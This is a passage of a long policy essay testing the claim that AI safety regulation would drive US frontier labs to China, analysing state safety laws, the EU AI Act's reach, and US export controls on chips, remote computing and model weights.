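# Whether safety regulation could push US frontier AI labs to China

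## What the claim says and which rules it is made against

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 American legislators have proposed many rules for these labs, and California and New York have enacted some. The rules cover testing, disclosure, incident reporting, outside audits and the release of highly capable models. They are meant to prevent severe harm, such as a biological attack planned with an AI system's help or the hacking of a power grid. They are usually called safety regulation, which distinguishes them from rules on privacy, bias or copyright.

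Opponents of AI safety regulation often argue that it would drive American AI development to China. This can mean two things. The relocation claim is that a US lab would move its headquarters, research or models to China to escape the rules. The competitive claim is more modest: the lab would stay where it is, but the rules would slow it down and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek would gain on it. The two claims need different evidence, and someone who finds the relocation claim absurd may still have good reason to worry about the competitive one.

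### The warning from 2023 to 2026

The latest round of the debate began on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The next day, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and said, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted "some guardrails" but feared that the country might "lose our edge in the global competition on this with China." An Associated Press report published by ABC13 Houston, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), quotes both men.

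On 14 September Trump went further on Truth Social, his social network. RedState's *Trump* (2026) reproduces a post in which he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and added that "the only one that is happy about it is China". According to WLRN, he also wrote that day that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy". So Trump predicts that China would win and American companies would fail, but not that the companies would move.

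Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had made the same case sixteen months earlier. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), he said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." In his opening statement, published in the official hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he said the American and European economies were virtually identical in size in 1993, but the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. He added that EU firms attract only 6 percent of the world's funding for AI startups, which he blamed on European regulation.

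The comparison gives limited support to a warning about safety rules. Cruz attributed the growth gap to both technology and the shale boom, and he did not separate rules on severe risks from Europe's other regulations. He thought the Biden administration's limits on chip exports would have "handed over" markets to China, but he too said nothing about companies leaving.

The argument has been part of the debate over chatbots almost from the start. In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Fox News reported on a panel at the Milken Institute's annual conference. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said "we have to make sure we move fastest on the technology." The investor Elad Gil called regulation premature. Ashton Kutcher, an actor who also runs a venture capital firm, said that "if we start to pull back reins too quickly, we will lose." Kutcher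 also said, in a point that later users of the argument tend to omit, that Chinese developers have a handicap of their own because they cannot risk a model that contradicts the Communist Party.

The warning then spread to other targets and to both parties. OpenAI applied it to copyright in March 2025, arguing that China was unlikely to respect American or European intellectual property and that strict rules would leave US labs at a disadvantage (Fortune, 2025). Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* collects more examples, including one from Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and one from a technology lobbyist who favored a ten-year ban on state AI laws: "A fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, spoke of "slipping behind China" when he criticized California's rules in *California AI regulations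 affect everyone in the U.S.* In the summer of 2026, the conservative Heritage Foundation's commentary *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* cited two strong new Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, as a reason to stop worrying about AI and start worrying about China.

All of these speakers make the competitive claim. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, of Peking University, calls the reasoning behind it the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri reconstructs the argument as needing three premises: that a lead won by deregulating would last, that safety rules slow innovation appreciably, and that the extra speed does more for national security than the oversight would. Abiri thinks all three are false. The list is useful even to readers who disagree, because showing only that a rule costs money does not support any of the three.

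### Who says that labs would move to China

A search found no one who explicitly says that US frontier labs would move to China, though a few remarks come close. The search was not exhaustive, and such a statement may well exist, but the leading opponents of safety regulation do not base their case on that claim.

On 29 September 2026, Trump said that if local opposition to data centers continued, "they'll be forced to go overseas or other locations", according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. He was referring to neighbors' objections to the power and water that data centers use. He did not mention safety rules or labs, and did not name China as the destination.

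*The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, an essay in the student publication Stanford Review, comes closer to the subject. It warns that conflicting state laws could "kneecap AI development or push it overseas." It names China as the rival that would benefit but does not say where "overseas" is.

Companies have occasionally talked of leaving a jurisdiction. Abiri cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the European Union if its regulations proved too strict. OpenAI would have withdrawn from that market but remained in San Francisco. A similar argument followed in 2024 over whether AI companies would leave California. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that companies have already tried to use the possibility of relocation to bargain against regulation. The essay is the fullest discussion of the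 relocation claim, and it covers moves from the United States to any country, including allies. It concludes that the executive branch could stop a departure and probably would.

The relocation claim therefore comes mostly from how listeners interpret looser phrases. It still needs an answer, because people can easily take "push it overseas" to mean that labs would relocate. But anyone who encounters the warning at a hearing should first ask which of the two the speaker means.

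### What would have to move, and what would count as evidence

"Moving a lab" is ambiguous. The Redwood essay says that a company trying to escape the US government's reach would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it. Money is a matter for investors and banks. The other four things a lab might send abroad are its legal headquarters, research staff, model weights and computing.

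The legal headquarters is where the parent company is registered. Changing it is a matter of corporate law and could be done without moving any researchers or data centers. Staff can also move abroad individually, and some do. In the LessWrong comments on the Redwood essay *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, its author conceded that American researchers could probably move abroad and join foreign companies, but maintained that they could not take the intellectual property, the money or enough chips with them.

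Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored in a file and, with the model's architecture, are enough to run the model, so they are physically the easiest part of a lab to move. The essay says moving a lab's intellectual property is illegal, but one LessWrong reader replied that, as far as he knew, export restrictions did not cover AI weights. He also pointed out that a frontier lab need not own its data centers, so it could move to Europe and keep renting computing in the United States. That is true, but it weakens the threat to leave, because the American government could still cut off the lab's access to those data centers.

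The competitive claim also has variants. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the race into computing, models and applications, meaning how businesses, factories and armies use the models. A rule could delay the best American model without changing what anyone uses, or it could deter hospitals and small firms from using the model without delaying it. The first kind of loss shows up in the capability gap, which is the time a Chinese model takes to match a US model's performance, and the second shows up in what customers choose.

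| Version of the claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The headquarters moves | A lab registers its parent company in China, or prepares to, and gives the rule as its reason | The rule applies wherever the company has its registration |
| The research staff moves | Whole teams leave for Chinese employers after a rule passes, and cite it | Researchers stay, or leave for pay, visas or family |
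| The model weights move | A lab sends frontier weights to a Chinese entity, or applies for permission to | US law forbids the transfer, or the government would refuse permission |
| The computing moves | A lab secures chips in China comparable in number and quality to those it has at home | Such chips are not available there and the lab cannot bring its own |
| Chinese models gain on American ones | The capability gap shrinks faster than its earlier trend, and compliance explains the delay | Labs comply without delaying training or release, or Chinese progress slows along with American progress |
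| Customers turn to Chinese models | Buyers switch because a rule has delayed or restricted an American model | Buyers stay, or switch for reasons such as price |

The fifth row is the hardest to test. A shrinking gap proves little by itself, because chip smuggling, changes in export policy and Chinese research can all shrink it while a safety law is in force. An American slowdown also wouldn't necessarily favor China, because Chinese developers make heavy use of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who compares the US to a speedboat towing China as a water skier, so that if the boat slows, the skier slows too. The analogy overstates China's dependence if Chinese labs can also advance on their own, and how far they can do so is an empirical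 question.

### The rules

Everything then depends on which rule the speaker has in mind. The enacted state laws are mostly about disclosure.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only very large training runs cross. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These large developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and describe how they secure unreleased weights against theft. Developers must report a serious safety incident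 to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes much the same requirements on the same companies. It is stricter on timing, giving companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, and on repeat violations, for which the maximum penalty rises from $1 million to $3 million. Neither law requires a lab to get a licence or official approval before it releases a model. Penalties of this size give a company with revenue above $500 million little reason to change countries.

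Illinois' SB 315 would require safety reports like those required by the California and New York laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it in May 2026, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). The labs still want a single federal standard, but they have become more open to matching state laws as a way to get one. Their support is decent evidence that they do not expect such duties to ruin them, but it does not prove the rules are harmless, since a large company may welcome costs that a smaller rival cannot afford. Vice President JD Vance voiced a similar suspicion, saying that companies "begging the government to regulate them" looked to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*.

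At the federal level, Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a voluntary 30-day testing period before a model's release. Because labs can legally decline, the order is not safety regulation in the strict sense, but it is useful for estimating how long testing could delay a release. A lab that took part and held back its model for the whole period would lose a month.

Bills before Congress would go further. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, would require audits scaled to a company's revenue and resources. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that defied such an order could face civil or criminal penalties, WLRN reports. Senators were meanwhile discussing a "duty of care", under which the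 commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. The negotiators included Cruz and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, who said that Congress could act "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race", according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 that they would introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. Their summary, as quoted by WLRN, defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate humans. A company that complies with SB 53 can still build whatever it likes, whereas the ban would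 prohibit the very technology the labs exist to build. If the ban applied only to American companies, the competitive claim would have real force, because a lab would for the first time have a reason to leave that money could not remove. The dangers of such a ban are not an argument against a reporting law like SB 53.

The same mistake occurs with rules that have little to do with severe harm. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires institutions that use AI in decisions about people to check every year for discrimination and to offer appeals. Astral Codex Ten, which argues for safety regulation, accepts that such a law could hold back American adoption of AI, because its costs fall on schools, hospitals and small businesses. Even if that is right about Colorado, it is weak evidence about a law whose main duties fall on a handful of very large developers.

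### The order of the questions

Once the rule and the claim are clear, five questions remain. The first four test the claim that labs would relocate, and a firm "no" to any one of them refutes it, while the fifth is separate from the other four.

1. **Would a move escape the rule?** If the law applies to any company that offers its model in the state or country, a lab that moves its offices and keeps its American customers has gained nothing.
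2. **Could the lab leave with what it needs?** Weights, chips and know-how are each subject to different parts of US export law, and a lab that arrives in China without them is only a group of talented people looking for work.
3. **Would its backers allow it?** Investors, cloud providers and the US government, which is a customer as well as a regulator, would all have a say.
4. **Would China be easier?** Many in Washington believe that China cannot or will not regulate its AI industry, so that American rules would amount to unilateral disarmament. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that Chinese rules on algorithms go back to 2021.
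5. **If the lab stays, how much ground does it lose?** The answer should come in units of time, for the particular rule, and then in customers.

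## Whether moving would free a lab from US safety rules

A legislature can tie a rule for AI developers to where a company is registered, where it trains the model, or where it offers the model to customers. Moving its headquarters frees a lab only from rules that depend on registration. None of the three state laws on frontier models depends on it, and neither does the European Union's AI Act. The relocation claim assumes that safety regulation works like tax, which a company can sometimes lower by moving its legal home abroad because tax depends partly on where the company is resident.

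### What brings a developer under each law

SB 53, as enacted (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The definition does not mention California, a headquarters or a customer. Read literally, it includes a company in Shanghai that has trained a large enough model and never sold anything to a Californian. A court would probably require some connection with the state before fining such a company, and having customers there would be the obvious one. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads all three state laws in roughly that way in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, concluding that they reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which means "effectively, any major frontier developer in the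 world".

Avoiding SB 53 through corporate restructuring would also be hard. The $500 million revenue threshold for the law's heavier duties includes the revenue of every company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. A lab therefore could not qualify as a small firm by putting a small Californian subsidiary under a Chinese parent. The law does not limit the total to revenue earned in California. The computing threshold includes fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so starting a model abroad and finishing it at home would not lower the total.

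Section 1425 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits the law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Because deployment there is enough, a lab with no staff in New York still falls under the law once it makes its model available to customers in the state.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's SB 53 has no such clause. It adds that the clause could help New York defend its law under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far a state may burden trade with other states. SB 53's broader wording may therefore be easier to challenge in court. A lab that thinks the law reaches too far can sue without leaving California, which costs much less than moving to China.

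Governor JB Pritzker also signed Illinois' SB 315 into law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer may not build, offer or run a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State" unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. The bill's other duties, like California's, depend on whether the developer trained the model, and do not specify where. The signed act may differ in detail from this version.

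The European Union's AI Act is the most explicit about foreign companies. Under Article 2, it applies to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". It therefore already covers a San Francisco lab that offers its models in the EU, and would still cover that lab if it moved to Shanghai. Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before offering such a model. The representative must keep the technical documentation for ten years and cooperate with the authorities. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

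| Law | Registration in the jurisdiction | Training the model there | Offering the model there |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Not required | Not required | Not required by the wording, but a court would probably look for it |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Not required | Enough by itself | Enough by itself |
| SB 315 (Illinois), disclosure statement | Not required | Enough by itself | Enough by itself |
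| EU AI Act | Not required | Not enough, because the Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market | Enough by itself |

### A lab that moves to Shanghai and keeps its Californian customers

Suppose a San Francisco lab with $10 billion in annual revenue moves its headquarters to Shanghai and keeps selling its model to businesses in California. Suppose also that the US government allows the move, which is doubtful.

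On paper, the lab would keep all its duties under SB 53. It would have to publish its framework and model reports, report serious incidents, and send the state's emergency office a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the state's disclosure rule, requires a large developer to give its principal place of business and, if it is privately held, to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more. The developer must renew the statement whenever ownership of the model changes hands, so a lab that sold itself to a Chinese parent would have to tell New York officials who its new owners were. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is negligible for a company of this size.

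Some of these duties would become hard to enforce. California could still check whether the lab had posted its framework and report on its website, but it would struggle to find out whether engineers in Shanghai were following the framework or whether the lab had described its internal risks honestly, because the records and witnesses would be in China. The whistleblower protections would also lose much of their value, since an employee in Shanghai could not count on a California court to protect them from a Chinese employer.

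To fine a lab under SB 53, California's attorney general has to sue. The state could collect more easily from a lab with paying customers in California, which would probably have a subsidiary, a bank account or unpaid invoices in the United States. The state would have far less to seize from a developer that had no American business and put its weights online for anyone to download.

The lab could try to avoid SB 53 by giving up its Californian customers. If 60 percent of its $10 billion in annual revenue came from the United States, and Californians bought in proportion to their roughly 12 percent share of the population, it would lose $720 million a year. That equals 720 fines at the law's maximum of $1 million per violation. A lab with $500 million in revenue and the same mix of customers would lose $36 million, or 36 maximum fines. Leaving all three states, which have about a fifth of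 the American population, would cost the larger lab roughly $1.3 billion a year. These shares are assumptions, and they probably understate California's, because so many software companies there buy AI services.

A lab that gave up its Californian customers but stayed in San Francisco would still be within reach of California's courts, and SB 53 as written would still apply to it. To get out of the state's practical reach, the lab would have to give up both its Californian customers and its Californian offices, but moving the offices to Texas would serve that purpose as well as moving them to Shanghai.

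A lab might also avoid most of New York's law without moving anyone, by changing what it sells there. According to MultiState, the final law leaves out models made by distillation, which an earlier version included. The lab could therefore train its largest model outside New York, keep it in-house and offer New Yorkers only a distilled version.

### The SB 1047 warnings of 2024

The best-documented warning that a safety law would drive AI companies away came in the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. The bill was meant to prevent people from using AI to carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or develop chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

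On 21 August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. He warned that it would slow innovation and cause the state's "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs" to look for better prospects elsewhere (OpenAI, 2024). His warning about companies came from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who had written of a "real risk" that they would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California." Kwon did not say that OpenAI itself would leave.

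Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the idea of companies fleeing California a "tired argument". He noted that the bill would still apply to businesses that offered their services to Californians, even if they were headquartered elsewhere. That is a good answer to the threat to incorporate in another jurisdiction, but a weaker one to Lofgren's other possibility, that companies would keep their models out of California. A lab that did so could avoid a rule that depends on customers, but it would lose the revenue from those customers, so the threat is believable only when compliance costs more than the market is worth.

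Kwon did not say where the engineers would go, but his proposed remedy, federal regulation, suggests that he feared losing them to other American states rather than to China. Federal rules would apply equally in California and Texas, which would remove a reason to choose one over the other, but they would do nothing by themselves to keep an engineer from leaving the country. Kwon mentioned China only as a competitor, when he argued that federal rules would help the United States keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China".

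Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, so nobody found out whether the warning was right. He then convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as taking a "very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency. If companies stay under SB 53, that does not prove they would have stayed under SB 1047.

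### What the labs did once the laws arrived

Anthropic supported SB 53 before Newsom signed it, while OpenAI kept pressing for national rules. In a later letter to Newsom, OpenAI argued that consistent federal guidelines were the best way to encourage innovation and "maintain America's edge over the PRC" (China). Both companies endorsed the Illinois bill in May 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

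OpenAI's position is the more telling of the two, because in 2024 it warned that people and companies would leave California. Since then, it has sought to change who writes the rules. Federal law could replace the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A lab that dislikes dealing with several states could get much of what it hopes to gain from moving by lobbying in Washington, while keeping its staff, data centers and customers.

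Public endorsements are limited evidence because they do not show where labs have placed their researchers or rule out that some company has moved a team in response to a safety law. SB 53 had been in force for only nine months by the end of September 2026. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027, so nobody has yet seen how labs respond to compulsory audits.

### If a future rule applied to training

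The best objection is that this argument depends on how current laws work. Congress could instead regulate training itself, for example by requiring a licence for every training run above a certain size or by temporarily halting the largest runs. If the rule covered only training in the United States, a lab could escape it by training abroad. A lab that wanted the new model mainly for its own research would not lose customers by doing so.

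Such a rule has become plausible, since the Frontier Act's power to suspend a company's AI development already comes close to one. The lawmakers behind the three state laws, Senator Scott Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, also want to go beyond disclosure. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, they ask the leading companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with independent verification. Such a pact could bind its members wherever they trained their models, so it would be harder to avoid by moving abroad than a statute limited to American territory.

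Legislators could close part of the gap by making sales in the United States depend on how the developer trained the model. A lab that trained a model in Shanghai without supervision could not then sell it to an American hospital. SB 53 already works somewhat like this, since its definition of a developer does not depend on where the training took place. The approach would fail against a lab that was willing to give up the American market or never meant to release the model.

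But even a lab with a good reason to train abroad would not have to choose China. It could choose Britain, Singapore or the Gulf states, which are also outside American territory. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, already does frontier research in Britain. Britain and Singapore have relied mainly on guidance and voluntary testing for advanced models and have no close equivalent of SB 53. The Gulf states have money and energy, and in 2025 OpenAI announced a large data center project in Abu Dhabi. American chip licensing varies among these places, but it is strictest toward China.

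China's attractions include many skilled engineers and a very large domestic market. A lab that cared most about those might move there even without a new American rule. But a lab that only wanted to escape a limit on training could get the same relief in Britain or Singapore, with much less political difficulty.

An American training rule could therefore push some research abroad, which is a fair argument against writing one carelessly. But that research would more likely go to London or Abu Dhabi than to China, and the US government can ask friendly governments to adopt the same rule. China becomes a more plausible destination only if those governments agree and Beijing does not. It might then be one of the few places where a lab could legally do the training, provided the lab could get its weights, chips and know-how there.

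## What export controls would let a lab take to China

A lab that chose China would have to get its chips, models and expertise there, and American export law treats these very differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to be sent abroad. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations, includes a list of sensitive items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Companies can usually send an unlisted item to China without a licence, unless they know it is going to a forbidden user or use, or BIS tells them they need one.

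US export controls cover advanced AI chips. They also covered model weights from January 2025 until November 2026, though only formally and not in practice.

### Chips

The relevant entries are 3A090, for advanced chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. They cover the H100, an Nvidia chip that many labs have used to train frontier models, and its faster successors. Exporters need a licence to send these chips to China. Since November 2023 they have also needed one to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5).

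BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the ownership test still applies. Companies had questioned this after the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule (Holland & Knight, 2026). That rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, and it had moved the ownership test to a different part of the regulations. The requirement covers subsidiaries "regardless of where those entities are physically located", according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A lab with a parent company in Shanghai therefore could not avoid the requirement by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Norway.

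BIS would probably refuse the licence. Direct sales to China or to companies headquartered there face a presumption of denial, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). However, BIS considers some lower-performance chips bound for China or Macau case by case.

BIS created that exception in January 2026 for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country, and the exports must not use up factory capacity needed for American orders. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the exporter must also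 confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely and after the sale.

A lab that moved to China would need US permission to export H200s there and, in practice, Chinese permission to import them. Chinese officials have discouraged domestic companies from buying the chips, partly to protect demand for Chinese-made ones. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told their agents not to let H200s in, and that officials had told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Later that month, Reuters reported that the Chinese government had approved a first batch of imports.

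A lab that moved to China would at best be working with old hardware, Nvidia's H200 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the H200 a processing rating of 15,832 and the newer B300 a rating of 54,000. To match 100,000 B300s in an American data center, the lab would need about 341,000 H200s, plus the buildings and electricity to run them.

The lab could also try to take the chips it already owned, but shipping a used H100 to China is subject to the same export controls as selling a new one there. Since the H100 has the same processing rating as the H200, the lab might ask for the same case-by-case review. However, the conditions for that review are written for manufacturers selling new products, and the lab would be asking to move a leading American AI company's computing power out of the country.

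The legal basis for these controls is firm, because Congress set up the export-control system to license shipments of sensitive hardware. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, whereas SB 53 imposes fines. The policy is less stable than the law, though. BIS loosened the terms for the H200 without a vote in Congress, and it could loosen or tighten them again.

### Rented computing

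Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reviews those opinions. Data centers in Southeast Asia benefited, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of American AI chips.

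BIS closed most of that route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 (15 C.F.R. § 744.24). The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data center if the sender knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has 15,832 units, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold.

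The rule would be hard to avoid by splitting up the computing or the company:

- Capacity in several data centers counts together if they share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
- A separate company in a third country cannot train the model on the lab's behalf, because the rule also covers computing used to train or supply models for a Chinese company, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.
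- A chip seller has to find out who the data center's customers are and who owns them. If the data center refuses to tell, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

The rule excludes recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, but not systems that generate text or software. BIS considers licence applications case by case rather than presuming denial, so the outcome for a relocated frontier lab is less certain than it is for direct chip sales. But BIS wrote the rule to keep this much computing from Chinese companies, and it has little reason to approve one of the largest requests it could receive.

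### A lab with 200,000 H100s

Suppose a lab uses 200,000 H100s in data centers outside both the United States and China, then moves its headquarters to Shanghai. The chips' combined rating would be about 3.17 billion units, 264 times the threshold. Without a licence, the lab could keep using only 757 of them, or 0.38 percent.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which SB 53 starts to apply, would take the full fleet about 15 days and the 757 chips more than ten years. An H100's rating corresponds to about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and these estimates assume that training achieves 40 percent of that speed.

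The lab could need a licence even for those 757 chips. BIS says an older control, § 744.23(a)(3), already requires one where a Chinese company is the buyer or remotely uses more than half of a data center's capacity, and that control has no 12-million-unit minimum. The lab could therefore rely on the 757-chip allowance only in data centers where other customers used most of the capacity.

The lab also could not count on a grace period. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days to get a licence. A lab that moved later would change how its data centers were used, and National Law Review (2026) notes that a data center must get authorization for such a change even if its chips arrived lawfully and have not moved.

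The result is different for chips inside the United States, because § 744.24 does not cover them. It restricts exports, reexports and transfers "in-country", and the regulations define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. A note to the rule refers to the "foreign data center", and the rule's preamble refers to "data centers outside of the United States". Several law firms describe the rule as applying to data centers anywhere in the world, but that describes where an exported chip might go, and a chip that stays in the United States has not been exported. BIS (2026) also announced the rule as a response to computing arrangements "in third countries", which supports this reading.

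If the lab instead had 150,000 of its H100s in Texas and 50,000 in Malaysia, moving the headquarters would put only the Malaysian chips under the rule. They would still exceed the threshold 66 times over. The lab could keep using the chips in Texas from Shanghai unless the government found another way to stop it.

That is a substantial gap, but it does little to support the relocation claim. A lab that left to escape a federal limit on training would have to stop training in Texas, and § 744.24 would cover its computing in third countries.

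The lab would also lose an advantage in Southeast Asia. The November rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the final recipient or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. For exempt shipments, the exporter only has to file monthly reports. An American lab can therefore keep adding chips in Singapore and Malaysia without a licence, but it would need one if it had a Shanghai parent. It might then rent from an American cloud company that still qualified for the exemption, but § 744.24 would apply to the rented computing. A lab that moved to London would also lose the exemption for chips it bought itself, but § 744.24 would not treat it as a Chinese customer.

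The legal basis for controlling remote access is weaker than for controlling chip shipments. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed that power. BIS then issued the rule without the bill. A court would probably find it easier to uphold the part of the rule that stops a seller from shipping new chips to a data center with a forbidden customer, because the shipment is still an export. The harder case is a foreign data center that already has its chips and starts selling time on them to a Shanghai lab.

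BIS also claims that some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The rule is interim, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, but it is in force. Few data center operators would risk their supply of American chips to test it for one customer.

### Model weights

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule created ECCN 4E091, an export control entry for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. A lab would have needed a licence to send such weights to China. However, the requirement never had any practical effect because the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that the rule "has never been enforced".

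The control stayed in the regulations for 18 months after that announcement, until the November 2026 rule removed it, though some accounts date its end to the announcement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS also removed a companion provision, § 734.9(l), which had extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

None of the law firms' summaries mentions a replacement, so closed weights are probably now an unlisted item, and a lab could send them to its own new office in Shanghai without a licence as long as no other prohibition applied. The lab would still need a licence if it knew that the weights were going to Chinese military intelligence, to certain weapons programs or to a company on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign organizations. The LessWrong reader who doubted that export restrictions covered AI weights was close to right, and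 the Redwood Research essay's claim that moving a lab's intellectual property is illegal overstates the present rules.

That conclusion is somewhat uncertain, because the regulations also control information necessary to develop certain listed items, and a model that can design advanced chips might contain such information. The lab's lawyers would probably ask BIS for a ruling before letting anyone send the file, and that request would alert the government to the plan.

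BIS can require a licence for a particular export by sending the company an is-informed letter, without first publishing a new rule. But it has to know about the transfer before it happens, and without a letter, little would slow the transfer itself. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes and would reach Shanghai in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection.

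### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

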